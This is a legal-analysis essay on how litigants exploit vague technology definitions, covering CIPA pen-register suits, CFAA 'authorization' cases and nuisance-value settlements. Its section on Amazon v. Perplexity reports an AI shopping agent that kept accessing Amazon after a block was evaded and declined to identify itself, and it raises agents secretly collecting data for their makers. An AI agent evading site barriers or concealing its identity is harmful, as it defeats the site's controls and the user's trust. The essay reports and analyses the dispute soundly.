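# How Litigants Exploit Vague Technology Definitions, and What This Implies for AI Law

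## What a legal definition does, and what it means to exploit one

Most modern statutes, the laws that legislatures pass, define some of the words they use. These definitions largely set a statute's scope, meaning the people, products and acts it applies to. If a law requires companies to test every "AI system", whether a company must test its product depends on whether the product meets the definition, however dangerous or harmless it is. So lawyers often argue about definitions before anything else, and people with money at stake work hard to get a product or an act treated as inside or outside a definition. These disputes are common under technology laws because their drafters have to describe things that keep changing.

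A few words can greatly change what a definition covers. In 2018 Congress enacted its first definition of artificial intelligence, a list of five alternatives in a defense bill. One of them covers a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". If that were the whole definition, a company could assign an employee to look over the system's output and argue that the definition no longer applied. Under the full list the argument fails, because another alternative covers any set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task. The loophole can open when a drafter copies only part of the list into another law. *Defining Technologies of Our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, reports from conversations with legislative staff that drafters often reuse definitions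 whole, trim them or combine them, with little awareness of the assumptions behind them. The 2018 definition also served to help the Department of Defense plan and budget, where covering too much probably does little harm. It would do considerably more harm in a law with fines.

### Vague, broad, ambiguous, outdated

People complain that all sorts of wording is "vague", but litigants do different things with different kinds of unclear term.

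A vague term has borderline cases that the text does not settle. A park rule that bans vehicles plainly keeps out a truck, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it keeps out an electric scooter. A broad term clearly covers many things. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, gives the example of "person", which includes children, pianists and millionaires. A term can have either property without the other. The difference matters to a defendant, who can contest a borderline case in court but mostly has to ask the legislature for an exemption when a broad term plainly applies.

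An ambiguous term has two or more separate meanings, each of which may be precise. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA), the state's wiretap law, makes it an offense to attempt "to learn the contents" of a message "while the same is in transit". Grammatically, this could mean that the eavesdropper must read the message during transit, or that copying it then and reading it later is enough. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), a suit over tracking code on a clinic's website, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the second reading plausible in isolation but adopted the first.

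The same clause contains an outdated term, meaning one that lawmakers wrote for a technology now gone or transformed. The term is "in transit," which Chhabria thought clear enough. He read it as the trip from the sender to the intended recipient. On the web that trip ends almost at once, and the tracking company's copy left about 0.2 seconds after the original. He ruled that the company had not read anything in transit, but admitted that this was strange, because the company would have been doing effectively the same thing if its copy had arrived a moment earlier.

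Outdated terms can also cover too little. *The Technology Canon* (Finnegan, 2024) describes how "Captain Midnight" broke into HBO's satellite broadcast in 1986 to protest its prices. Prosecutors charged him only with a misdemeanor, transmitting an interfering signal without a license. Congress made interference with a communications satellite a felony the same year.

Vagueness is often deliberate. Lanius argues that it saves legislators time, spares them from setting an arbitrary cut-off, and leaves unforeseen cases to judges. He is responding to the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who thinks the benefits people credit to vagueness come from breadth. Either way, someone has to decide later what the definition covers, and in the United States the parties to a lawsuit usually pay for the litigation that settles it.

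### How an unclear term gets a weak claim paid

A dispute over a technology statute often begins with a demand letter, in which a claimant alleges a violation and offers to drop the matter for a stated sum. The threat is credible only if the statute has a private right of action, which lets individuals, not only officials, sue. If the firm does not pay, the claimant files a complaint, and the firm can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the alleged facts, even if true, would not violate the law. California state courts call this a demurrer.

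The next stage is discovery, when each side must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses. In a proposed class action, the judge decides at class certification whether one plaintiff may sue for everyone in the same position. Certification can turn a claim for thousands of dollars into one for millions. At summary judgment, the judge reviews the evidence and rules without a trial if no real factual dispute remains.

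A motion to dismiss lets a defendant end a lawsuit cheaply, but it tends to fail when a statutory term is unclear. When a term is clear, the judge can tell from the complaint alone if the statute doesn't cover the firm's conduct. When the term has borderline cases, the plaintiff's lawyer can describe that conduct in the statute's own words, and the judge may well decide that the question has to wait for evidence. Rosenberg and Shavell's *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (1985) makes the general point that a skilled plaintiff can write a complaint that survives the motion, and the defendant must then collect evidence for summary judgment, usually at considerable expense. According to *CIPA ECPA Website Tracking Privacy Litigation in 2026*, a review by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, some judges in California's website cases have accepted broad, internet-era readings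 of the wiretap law, especially on motions to dismiss.

Disagreement among judges keeps defendants in court longer, since a plaintiff can cite whichever ruling helps. Baker Donelson's *Green Light for CIPA*, another law firm's note, describes a November 2025 ruling in which a federal judge let a claim over Adidas's tracking code go forward after several other courts had dismissed nearly identical ones. In *Doe*, the plaintiff sued the clinic in October 2023, and her wiretap claim survived the early stage. Chhabria did not rule for the clinic until October 2025, and then "albeit without a great deal of confidence".

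What should a firm do when the letter arrives? Rosenberg and Shavell worked out the answer for a defendant who cares only about money. It pays when

demand < cost of defense + (probability of losing × damages)

and it never pays more than the damages themselves, because it could always just lose. Here is the inequality for a small plumbing firm that receives a demand for $15,000. Every figure is invented.

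| | Clear term | Unclear term |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a motion to dismiss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance that the motion fails | 0% | 50% |
| Further cost of defense if it fails | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of defense | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Chance of losing in the end | 0% | 5% |
| Damages if the firm loses | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected damages | $0 | $2,000 |
| Most the firm would pay | $10,000 | $37,000 |

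If the term is clear, the firm refuses the $15,000 demand and files its motion. If it is unclear, the firm pays, even though the plaintiff has a 95% chance of losing. The firm would have paid as much as $37,000, and only $2,000 of that reflects the chance that it broke the law. The rest is the cost of a defense that the unclear wording made longer.

The table assumes a plaintiff who would see the case through. A plaintiff who will give up at the first motion can extract only the cost of that motion, so the firm should refuse to pay such a person $15,000. But the threat still has value. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, a claimant spends $25 to file a $1,000 claim with a 1% chance of success. Everyone knows that the claimant will give up if the defendant fights, but the defendant still pays $180, because fighting costs $200. Under a rule that makes the loser pay both sides' costs, the winning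 defendant would get the $200 back and the claim would be worthless. Rosenberg and Shavell declined to recommend the rule just because it would make such claims worthless, since it would also change who files every other kind of suit.

A claim that settles cheaply can still be a good one. The same model covers a claimant with a 70% chance of winning $300 who would have to spend $250 to win it. Going to trial would lose this claimant money on average, but the defendant will still pay up to $200 to avoid the cost of a defense. The incentive to settle that rewards weak claims also lets wronged people with small losses recover something.

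Kozel and Rosenberg (2004), in *Solving the Nuisance-Value Settlement Problem*, conceded that there was little research on how common nuisance-value settlements are, though one medical malpractice study they cite found payments in 40% of the meritless cases. They count a settlement as nuisance-value only if both sides know that the court would readily reject the claim or defense. That excludes many disputes over unclear terms, where neither side knows what the court would do. They propose barring enforcement of any settlement until a judge has reviewed the merits, which would at least force a ruling on what the term means. It would also have forced the clinic to go through the full two years, unless the judge had reached the question sooner.

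### Three moves

Litigants and the firms they sue do three main things with a definition.

Widening a definition means arguing that a term covers conduct its drafters did not have in mind, usually to sue or threaten suit. Plaintiffs and their lawyers do most of this, and prosecutors do some. For example, Californians have sued ordinary websites for running a "pen register", a term that once meant a device for recording the numbers a telephone dials.

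Avoiding a definition means arranging a product, process or document so that it falls outside the definition but still has the effect the law regulates. Regulated companies do this mostly in product meetings and legal memos, which leave far less of a public record than a lawsuit, so counting only court cases underestimates how common it is.

Challenging a definition means asking a court to block a statute because its terms are too vague to be constitutional. US courts require that a law give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and not invite arbitrary enforcement. Criminal defendants raise this argument, as do companies and trade associations that can afford to sue before anyone enforces the law against them. Vagueness can affect a ruling even when no party raises it. The clinic in *Doe* never argued that CIPA was unconstitutionally vague, but Chhabria noted the possible problem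 as an additional reason to read the statute narrowly. His main reason was the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, even in a civil suit.

The moves reinforce each other, because each time a plaintiff persuades a judge that a term covers a new kind of conduct, the next defendant has a stronger argument that the term has no limits.

### When is it exploitation?

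All three moves can be legitimate. A lawyer is supposed to make the best argument the text allows, and a company that changes its product to escape a duty may be doing what the legislature wanted.

A law might put duties on hiring decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. One employer might have a recruiter who reads each application, has the time and authority to overrule the software, and sometimes does. Another might have a clerk who clicks "approve" on several hundred rankings an hour. Both would tell a regulator that a person decides. The first employer has complied, because applicants now get the human judgment the law was meant to secure, while the second has avoided the definition, because the software still decides.

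Privacy suits over website tracking differ widely in the harm they allege. The plaintiff in *Doe* had a diagnosis of anorexia when she visited the clinic's site in June 2022, and she began to see the clinic's ads on Facebook the same day. The site had promised that communications were "100% confidential", but tracking code sent Meta, Facebook's owner, the addresses of the pages she read. Other suits complain only that a site collected the visitor's IP address, the number that any computer must send to load any page. A California state judge, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026) reproduces, dismissed one such claim as "merely describing what happens every time any user accesses any website". Some federal judges do see a real injury, even without medical data, where the site passes the IP address to outside companies that track visitors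 for advertising.

A workable test for all of these cases is whether the result serves or defeats the statute's purpose. The attentive recruiter and the suit over leaked medical browsing serve it. The clicking clerk defeats it, and so, on most views, does a wiretap claim over a bare IP address. Who wins in court is a much weaker guide, since the woman whose anorexia research was sent to Meta lost, while many claims over IP addresses have survived motions to dismiss.

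The test's weakness is that people disagree about what a statute is for, and even one judge can hold conflicting views of it. Chhabria allowed that CIPA's purpose might call for treating Meta the same whether its copy arrived before or after the original. A few pages later he doubted that the legislature ever meant to treat companies that analyze web traffic as criminals. Finnegan proposes asking instead what "mischief", or concrete problem, the law was enacted to address. A judge can look that up outside the legislature, without guessing what lawmakers would have thought of a technology they had never seen. This helps, but someone still has to decide how to describe the mischief. Doe should lose if the problem in 1967 was people tapping telephones, but she has a strong case if it was strangers secretly listening in on private exchanges.

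The litigant's own conduct is firmer evidence, at least at the extremes. In July 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles restricted further privacy filings by Vivek Shah, who had sent companies large numbers of template demand letters and represented himself in court. Baker Donelson's *California Federal Court Declares Serial CIPA Plaintiff Vivek Shah a Vexatious Litigant* (2026) reports that Shah had been involved in at least 29 proceedings since 2021, none of which got past the early stage, and that he dropped cases when defendants moved to dismiss. Glaser Weil's *Serial CIPA Plaintiff Vivek Shah Declared Vexatious Litigant* (2026) adds that the judge also held it against Shah that he had run enough searches on the target sites to reach the minimum sum required in federal court. The judge concluded that Shah's purpose was "to harass defendants into coercive settlements". Doe, by comparison,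 litigated for two years and got a ruling. However, the judge did not decide whether the tracking tools Shah complained about broke the law, and a litigant with bad motives can still be right about a definition.

Legislators can always say what they want, and California's have now done so for the term "pen register." The signed text of the bill, in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), keeps the definition but lets only the state's Attorney General bring pen register claims against private parties over websites and apps. That settles what lawmakers wanted in 2026. But the Assembly committee found that the legislators who adopted the definition in 2015 had given little thought, if any, to online activity, so a judge may find that they had no purpose on that point.

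## "Without authorization": computer-access law used against workers, rivals and AI agents

In 1984, a House committee working on the first version of the main federal law on computer break-ins compared the crime it had in mind to "breaking and entering". Congress expanded that version into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986, and over the next decades employers, websites and prosecutors used it against people who had not broken into any computer. Since about 2012, courts have rejected many of these uses. In 2026, they had to decide what "without authorization" means for an AI agent that shops on its user's behalf.

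### What the CFAA covers

The provision behind most of these cases applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". The last term is broad but hardly vague. It covers any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which means practically every computer on the internet.

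Congress never defined "without authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access "to obtain or alter information in the computer" that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Neither phrase makes clear who gives permission, or how. A password can clearly set the limits, but a plaintiff can argue that an employee handbook, a website's terms of service or a lawyer's letter sets them too.

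Congress added a private right of action to the CFAA in 1994. The law firm Cooley's note *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists five things a civil plaintiff usually has to show: intentional access, a lack of authorization, information obtained, a protected computer, and at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The $5,000 minimum keeps fewer small disputes out of federal court than it appears to, because the CFAA defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including "the cost of responding to an offense" and of assessing the damage. Lost revenue also counts, but only "because of interruption of service". A company can therefore generate much of its loss by investigating. If its engineers cost $100 an hour, they reach the minimum after fifty hours of reading server logs, even if the logs show that the visitor harmed nothing.

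### Workplace policies and website terms

*EF Cultural v. Explorica* (2001) was a dispute between two sellers of student tours. Former EF employees had founded Explorica, and one of them hired a contractor to write a scraper, a program that copies data from web pages automatically. The scraper collected EF's prices, which anyone could look up one at a time on its website, and Explorica used them to undercut EF. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order against Explorica. It reasoned that the former employee had probably broken a confidentiality agreement by explaining EF's tour codes to the contractor, and that the scraper had therefore exceeded authorized access. Although the scraper had done no physical damage, the court counted as loss the roughly $21,000 EF had paid consultants to check whether anyone had compromised the site.

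Prosecutors made a similar argument about employees. David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to download contacts from its database for his new business. Their logins were valid, but company policy forbade them to pass the data on. Prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed their authorized access. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected those charges. The court reasoned that if breaking a computer-use policy were enough, playing sudoku at work or lying about one's looks on a dating site could be a federal crime.

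Nosal still went to prison. After his colleagues had also left and the firm had canceled their logins, they got back into the database with the password of his former assistant, who still worked there. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction for that in 2016. Korn/Ferry had withdrawn its permission, and the assistant could not restore it by lending out her password.

The prosecution of Lori Drew went further than either case. Drew, a Missouri mother, helped create a MySpace profile for an invented boy, which she and others used to befriend and then reject a 13-year-old girl. The girl killed herself. Missouri prosecutors filed no charges, so federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, near MySpace's servers, used computer-access law, though the harm had very little to do with computer intrusion. They argued that Drew had accessed the site without authorization because its terms of service required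 truthful information. A jury convicted her of misdemeanors in 2008. The trial judge threw out the verdict the next year, mainly because a crime defined by a website's terms would be unconstitutionally vague.

Mayer's *The "Narrow" Interpretation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* counts three federal appeals courts that had adopted the *Nosal* approach. Other appeals courts kept the wider reading, so where an employee worked partly determined whether misusing a database was a federal crime.

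### Who actually used the law

These three cases could be outliers. Jonathan Mayer, a lawyer and computer scientist, tested that in *Cybercrime litigation*, the first large empirical study of CFAA litigation. The study drew on hundreds of pleadings in all. It tracked how often plaintiffs and prosecutors invoked the law over time, and it sorted a detailed set of federal pleadings from 2012 by the facts they alleged.

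Most civil claims came from ordinary business and employment disputes, and few alleged sophisticated intrusions. The most common criminal case involved a low-level government employee mishandling data, although prosecutors also charged some serious offenders. Mayer also found the civil claims largely redundant because plaintiffs generally had other claims available for the same conduct.

The study counted pleadings, which contain unproven allegations, and missed disputes that ended in payment after a demand letter. Mayer had also taken part in two of the best-known CFAA prosecutions, those of Andrew Auernheimer and Aaron Swartz. And 2012 was early in the courts' narrowing of the law, so the mix of cases has probably changed since. Still, the data fit *EF Cultural* and *Nosal* much better than they fit the idea that companies use the law mainly against hackers.

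### *Van Buren* and the gates

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took up the disagreement among the appeals courts. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man for a loan, and the man reported him. As a test, the FBI had the man offer Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate, supposedly to find out whether a woman the man had met was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, although department policy allowed such searches only for law enforcement. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access.

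The Court reversed by six votes to three, and the decision depended on how to read the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that the phrase covered anyone who was not entitled to get the information in those circumstances, for instance because their purpose was corrupt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, read "so" as referring to the method the definition had just described, using a computer that one may access. Van Buren was entitled to get license plate records by that method, so his reason for getting them, however bad, was irrelevant to the CFAA.

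Barrett then applied the same yes-or-no test, which she called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", to both phrases. A court decides whether the person could enter the computer system at all for "without authorization", and whether they could enter the particular file, folder or database for "exceeds authorized access". She warned that the government's reading would criminalize reading the news on a work computer. She did not rely on lenity, Chhabria's main reason in *Doe*, because she thought the text was clear enough.

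Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that ordinary people judge whether someone is entitled to do something by their purpose in doing it. A valet, for example, may take your car to park it but not for a joyride. His argument has force because a police officer who sells information about a private citizen has done something seriously wrong, yet this part of the CFAA does not cover it after *Van Buren*.

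Barrett's majority opinion left a large question open when it declined, in a footnote, to decide whether a gate must be technological or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" could count too. Suppose a company keeps salaries in a payroll folder. If the handbook tells payroll staff to open it only for payroll work, and one of them opens it out of curiosity, *Van Buren* protects the employee, because the rule concerns purpose. If the system rejects the passwords of sales staff and a salesman hacks in, he has plainly gone through a closed gate. But if the handbook forbids sales staff to open the folder and no technical barrier stops them, *Van Buren* doesn't settle whether they lack authorization. The same question arises for the many websites whose terms forbid certain visitors or tools but whose servers let them in.

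### Scraping, and the $5,000 that decides cases

The data company hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict, among other things, which employees were likely to quit. In 2017 LinkedIn sent a letter demanding that it stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, and did so again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. The judges reasoned that public web pages are open to anyone, so the letter probably could not make hiQ's visits unauthorized. They did not settle the question because hiQ was asking only for a preliminary injunction, an order that protects one side while the case continues.

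This answered the footnote's question for pages that anyone can read, but hiQ still lost. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through scraping and fake profiles. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the case ended in a consent judgment, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. LinkedIn used contract law to get most of what it had sought under the CFAA, without reading public pages being treated as a crime.

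Ryanair accused Booking.com of using outside vendors to scrape the airline's site and buy tickets for resale. Ryanair had put its booking pages behind a customer login, and in July 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking had violated the CFAA by inducing a third party to enter those pages without authorization. The jury put the loss at $5,000, exactly the minimum the law required. In January 2025 the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved even that much loss as the CFAA defines it. Ryanair had relied heavily on the expense of its systems for blocking bots and verifying customers, and it could not tie enough of that expense to Booking.

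How many claims the definition of loss screens out depends on the judge. When Facebook sued Power Ventures, a start-up that let people manage several social networks in one place, the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that staff time spent investigating and responding to Power counted toward the $5,000 minimum loss. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court later remarked that the CFAA's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco relied on that remark to dismiss a CFAA claim by X, formerly Twitter, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used a borrowed login to study hate speech on the platform. The judge held that X's costs, which included an internal investigation, were not technological. Litigants in the Ninth Circuit can therefore cite *Power Ventures* to count the cost of an investigation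 or the X ruling to exclude it.

### When an AI agent does the shopping

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A user can tell the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.com. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The user's own browser, usually logged in to the user's account, sends every request to Amazon.

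Amazon objected in August 2025. According to its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. Perplexity also declined to have the Assistant identify itself in its user-agent string, the label a browser sends to a website. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued in November under the CFAA and its California counterpart.

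On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She relied on *Power Ventures*, in which users had given the start-up Power access to their Facebook accounts. The Ninth Circuit had held that once Facebook objected, Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. By Chesney's reasoning, Amazon's customers could not authorize Perplexity over Amazon's objection. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court put her order on hold within days. The court heard the appeal in June.

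Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity's servers looked at each page and chose the next step, whereas a browser that fills in your address only carries out your decision. Perplexity also knew that Amazon had refused, and kept going after the block. "That Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick makes it no less unlawful," Amazon argued in its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025). *Power Ventures* supports this view with the analogy that a bank can ban you for turning up with a shotgun, even if a friend lent you the key to a safe deposit box there.

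Perplexity's best argument is that it never accessed Amazon's computers itself. Its brief, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, pointed out that Amazon's own expert had found "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". The customer connected to Amazon, using a valid account and a new kind of browser. Amazon allowed that customer in but objected to the software. At the hearing, Stockopedia reported, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could also describe the user as handing Perplexity a key, and added, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy."

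On August 4 the Ninth Circuit accepted Perplexity's account and lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person, so the Assistant cannot be the one who accesses Amazon: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool". Perplexity did not access Amazon either, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. It set *Power Ventures* aside because the court in that case had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on authorization.

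The rule of lenity supported the result because the same words govern criminal prosecutions. The judges worried that under Amazon's reading, its own customers could become accomplices to a crime by asking a browser to buy something. Courts have narrowed the CFAA mainly in this way, by requiring a company that wants a broader reading of a term to defend it as criminal law.

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

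Chesney thought a user's permission does not authorize an agent once the site objects. The Ninth Circuit found no access by Perplexity, so it did not need to decide whether any access was authorized or whether Amazon had lost $5,000, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. The court also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access. *Power Ventures* remains binding, so a developer whose agent logs in to customers' accounts from the developer's own servers faces a real risk of liability once a site tells the developer to stop.

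### Where the computer sits

Developers can design their products around the ruling's definition. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. Suppose two companies sell the same shopping agent, but one company's agent runs in a browser on the customer's laptop and the other's runs in a browser in a data center. If both agents make the same purchase over the retailer's objection, only the company using the data center faces much legal risk under the CFAA, although a law against break-ins has no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

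Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects to the ruling on this ground, noting that agents are moving to their providers' servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, works on its own virtual computer. Wu proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out a user's errand shares the user's authorization. The presumption would end when the provider used the session for its own projects, such as collecting data.

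This is fairer to the two toaster sellers, and it closes a loophole, because a local agent that secretly collected data for its maker would lose its protection. But it would cost more to apply. A judge can often tell from a product's design whose servers contacted whom, while whether an agent kept to its task depends on instructions that the website never sees. Wu accepts that some of the facts would have to come out in discovery, and a small developer could spend a great deal proving that its product is honest. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees a similar problem in the ruling, since the judges hinted that a provider could cross some line but didn't say where it was. Goldman expects inconsistent outcomes and high defense costs.

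The ruling also leaves customers exposed, because if they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might sue them. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Perplexity points out in its brief that Amazon's Conditions of Use bind Amazon's customers and not Perplexity. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use the Assistant, but Wu found no sign in the record that it had closed any. A shop would understandably rather sue another company than its own customers, and the CFAA seemed to offer a way to do that.

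Since losing, Amazon has turned to contract law, much as LinkedIn did. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated its Conditions of Use. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on a description of which machines communicated with which, so a serious error in that description could reopen the CFAA claim.

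The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief for Perplexity, welcomed the August ruling because it thinks large companies often use the CFAA to bully small ones. That fits some of this history, and Amazon does run its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites. But Amazon's complaint is about more than competition. The company says it wants agents to identify themselves, and a site that holds people's payment details has an ordinary reason to know whether a person or a program is using the account. The judges found Amazon's security evidence unconvincing, but that finding is limited to this record and this agent.

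### Keeping the law against intruders

Defenders of a broad CFAA usually argue that intruders adapt, so a law limited to known techniques would miss new ones. They also say a company that has told someone to stay out should not have to prove how sophisticated its security was. *Nosal* gives this some support. The people who borrowed the assistant's password did not break through any security system, yet the firm had good reason to call them intruders.

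But much of the CFAA would survive a narrower reading of "authorization". *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for Congress, lists seven categories of offense, including damaging computers with malicious code, trafficking in passwords and extortion by threats to computers. Someone who breaks in with a stolen password would also still be guilty of unauthorized access under any reading courts have adopted.

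The best-known proposal to narrow the CFAA's text came after the death of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist. Federal prosecutors had charged him under the CFAA and other laws for downloading millions of academic articles through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network, and he killed himself in January 2013 while awaiting trial. That June, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law, which would have deleted "exceeds authorized access" and defined "access without authorization" as obtaining information that one lacks authorization to obtain, by "knowingly circumventing one or more technological or physical measures" meant to keep unauthorized people out.

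The bill would have settled the question in the *Van Buren* footnote eight years before that decision, since a handbook or a page of terms is not a technological or physical measure. It clearly would not have covered Drew or Van Buren, and it clearly would have covered a hacker who exploits a security flaw. The borrowed password in *Nosal* is a harder case. Prosecutors would argue that using someone else's login circumvents the password system, and the defense would answer that the system worked as designed.

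Congress did not pass the bill when Lofgren and Wyden introduced it, or when they reintroduced it in 2015. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted part of the idea as policy, telling prosecutors not to bring charges that rest only on a breach of a website's terms. The policy does not bind private plaintiffs such as Amazon.

Aaron's Law would not have given Amazon and Perplexity a certain answer either. Amazon put up a technological measure, and Perplexity, on Amazon's account, knowingly got around it. Perplexity would reply that the barrier was aimed at a kind of browser, and that the people using the browser were paying customers entitled to see their own accounts. The lawyers would have argued about who counts as an "unauthorized" individual, the word Congress left undefined in 1986, instead of about "access."

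## "Pen register": how ordinary websites became wiretap defendants

CIPA, California's wiretap law, lets plaintiffs collect $5,000 per violation without having lost anything, whereas a company that sues under the CFAA has to show $5,000 of loss. Since 2023, plaintiffs have filed thousands of suits seeking CIPA damages, arguing that ordinary tracking code on a website is a "pen register", a term that lawmakers took from telephone surveillance.

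### A rule written for the police

When police wanted to know whom a suspect was calling, the telephone company attached a pen register to the suspect's line at its central office. The device recorded each number dialed, often with the time and length of the call, but captured no sound. A "trap and trace device" identified incoming callers. *Explaining pen register* (Rijo, 2026) traces the name "pen register" to Samuel Morse's 1840 telegraph patent, which described a register that marked paper tape with a pen.

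In 1979 the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* that police needed no warrant to use a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a phone, because callers voluntarily give those numbers to the phone company. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring a court order, which a government lawyer could get just by certifying that the information was likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act extended the federal definition of a pen register to the internet by adding "routing" and "addressing" information and by covering a "process" as well as a device.

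California had no pen register statute until 2015, when Assemblymember Ed Chau's bill, AB 929, copied the federal definition almost word for word. Legislators wanted to give police a state procedure that would satisfy federal law. But the new section 638.51 forbids "any person", not just the police, to install or use a pen register without a court order. The bill also put the section in the same chapter as the 1967 wiretap law, where an older provision lets anyone injured by a violation of the chapter sue for $5,000 or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. In 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that legislators had thought much about how the new section would interact with that provision.

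Read literally, section 638.51 gives an ordinary business no way to comply. Courts issue pen register orders to the police, and the section's exceptions, including the one for consent, cover only companies that provide communications services. Judges who apply the section to websites have accepted a visitor's consent as sufficient, but the text doesn't say that.

### From a page view to a pen register

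California's definition of a pen register covers a "device or process" used to record or decode "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". The information must come from "an instrument or facility" that sends a wire or electronic communication, and it can't include the communication's contents.

Suppose you open a bakery's website on your phone. Your browser requests the page from the bakery's server, and the page contains a few lines of code from an advertising company. The code makes your browser send a second request, to the advertising company. That request includes your IP address and often a cookie, a small file that lets the company recognize your browser when you return.

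A plaintiff would describe these events in the statute's words. Your request to the bakery was an "electronic communication", which California law defines as nearly any transfer of signals or data. Your phone was the instrument that sent it. Computers use IP addresses to deliver data, so your IP address is "addressing" information. The advertising company's code recorded the address, and running code is a "process". The bakery installed this process on your browser without a court order.

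Each step is a fair reading of the words taken one at a time, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone learned what you were reading. CIPA's older wiretap provision, section 631, covers only the contents of messages in transit, and the plaintiff in *Doe* lost on that point. Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026) explains that plaintiffs came to prefer section 638.51 for this reason. The evidence is also easy to gather, since a claimant can open a site, view the traffic the browser sends, and take a screenshot.

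### Federal judges say yes, state judges mostly say no

*Greenley v. Kochava* (2023) opened the way for pen register claims against ordinary websites, though the defendant was a data broker. Kochava, based in Idaho, gave app developers a software kit. The plaintiff alleged that the kit secretly collected the locations of people who used the apps, and that Kochava sold the data to clients such as Airbnb and Kroger. Kochava asked the federal court in San Diego to dismiss the pen register claim, arguing that the term covered only physical machines attached to phone lines.

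The court refused. As K&L Gates' *Pen Register and Trap and Trace Claims* (2024) recounts, the court called the definition "vague and inclusive" and reasoned that software could qualify if it collects data about consumers and ties the data together by "unique fingerprinting", which means combining details of a device until they single out its owner. "Broad" would have been more accurate than "vague", since the word "process" in the definition plainly covers software. The text doesn't settle whether the whole definition, written to describe a police tool, covers a business that is watching its customers.

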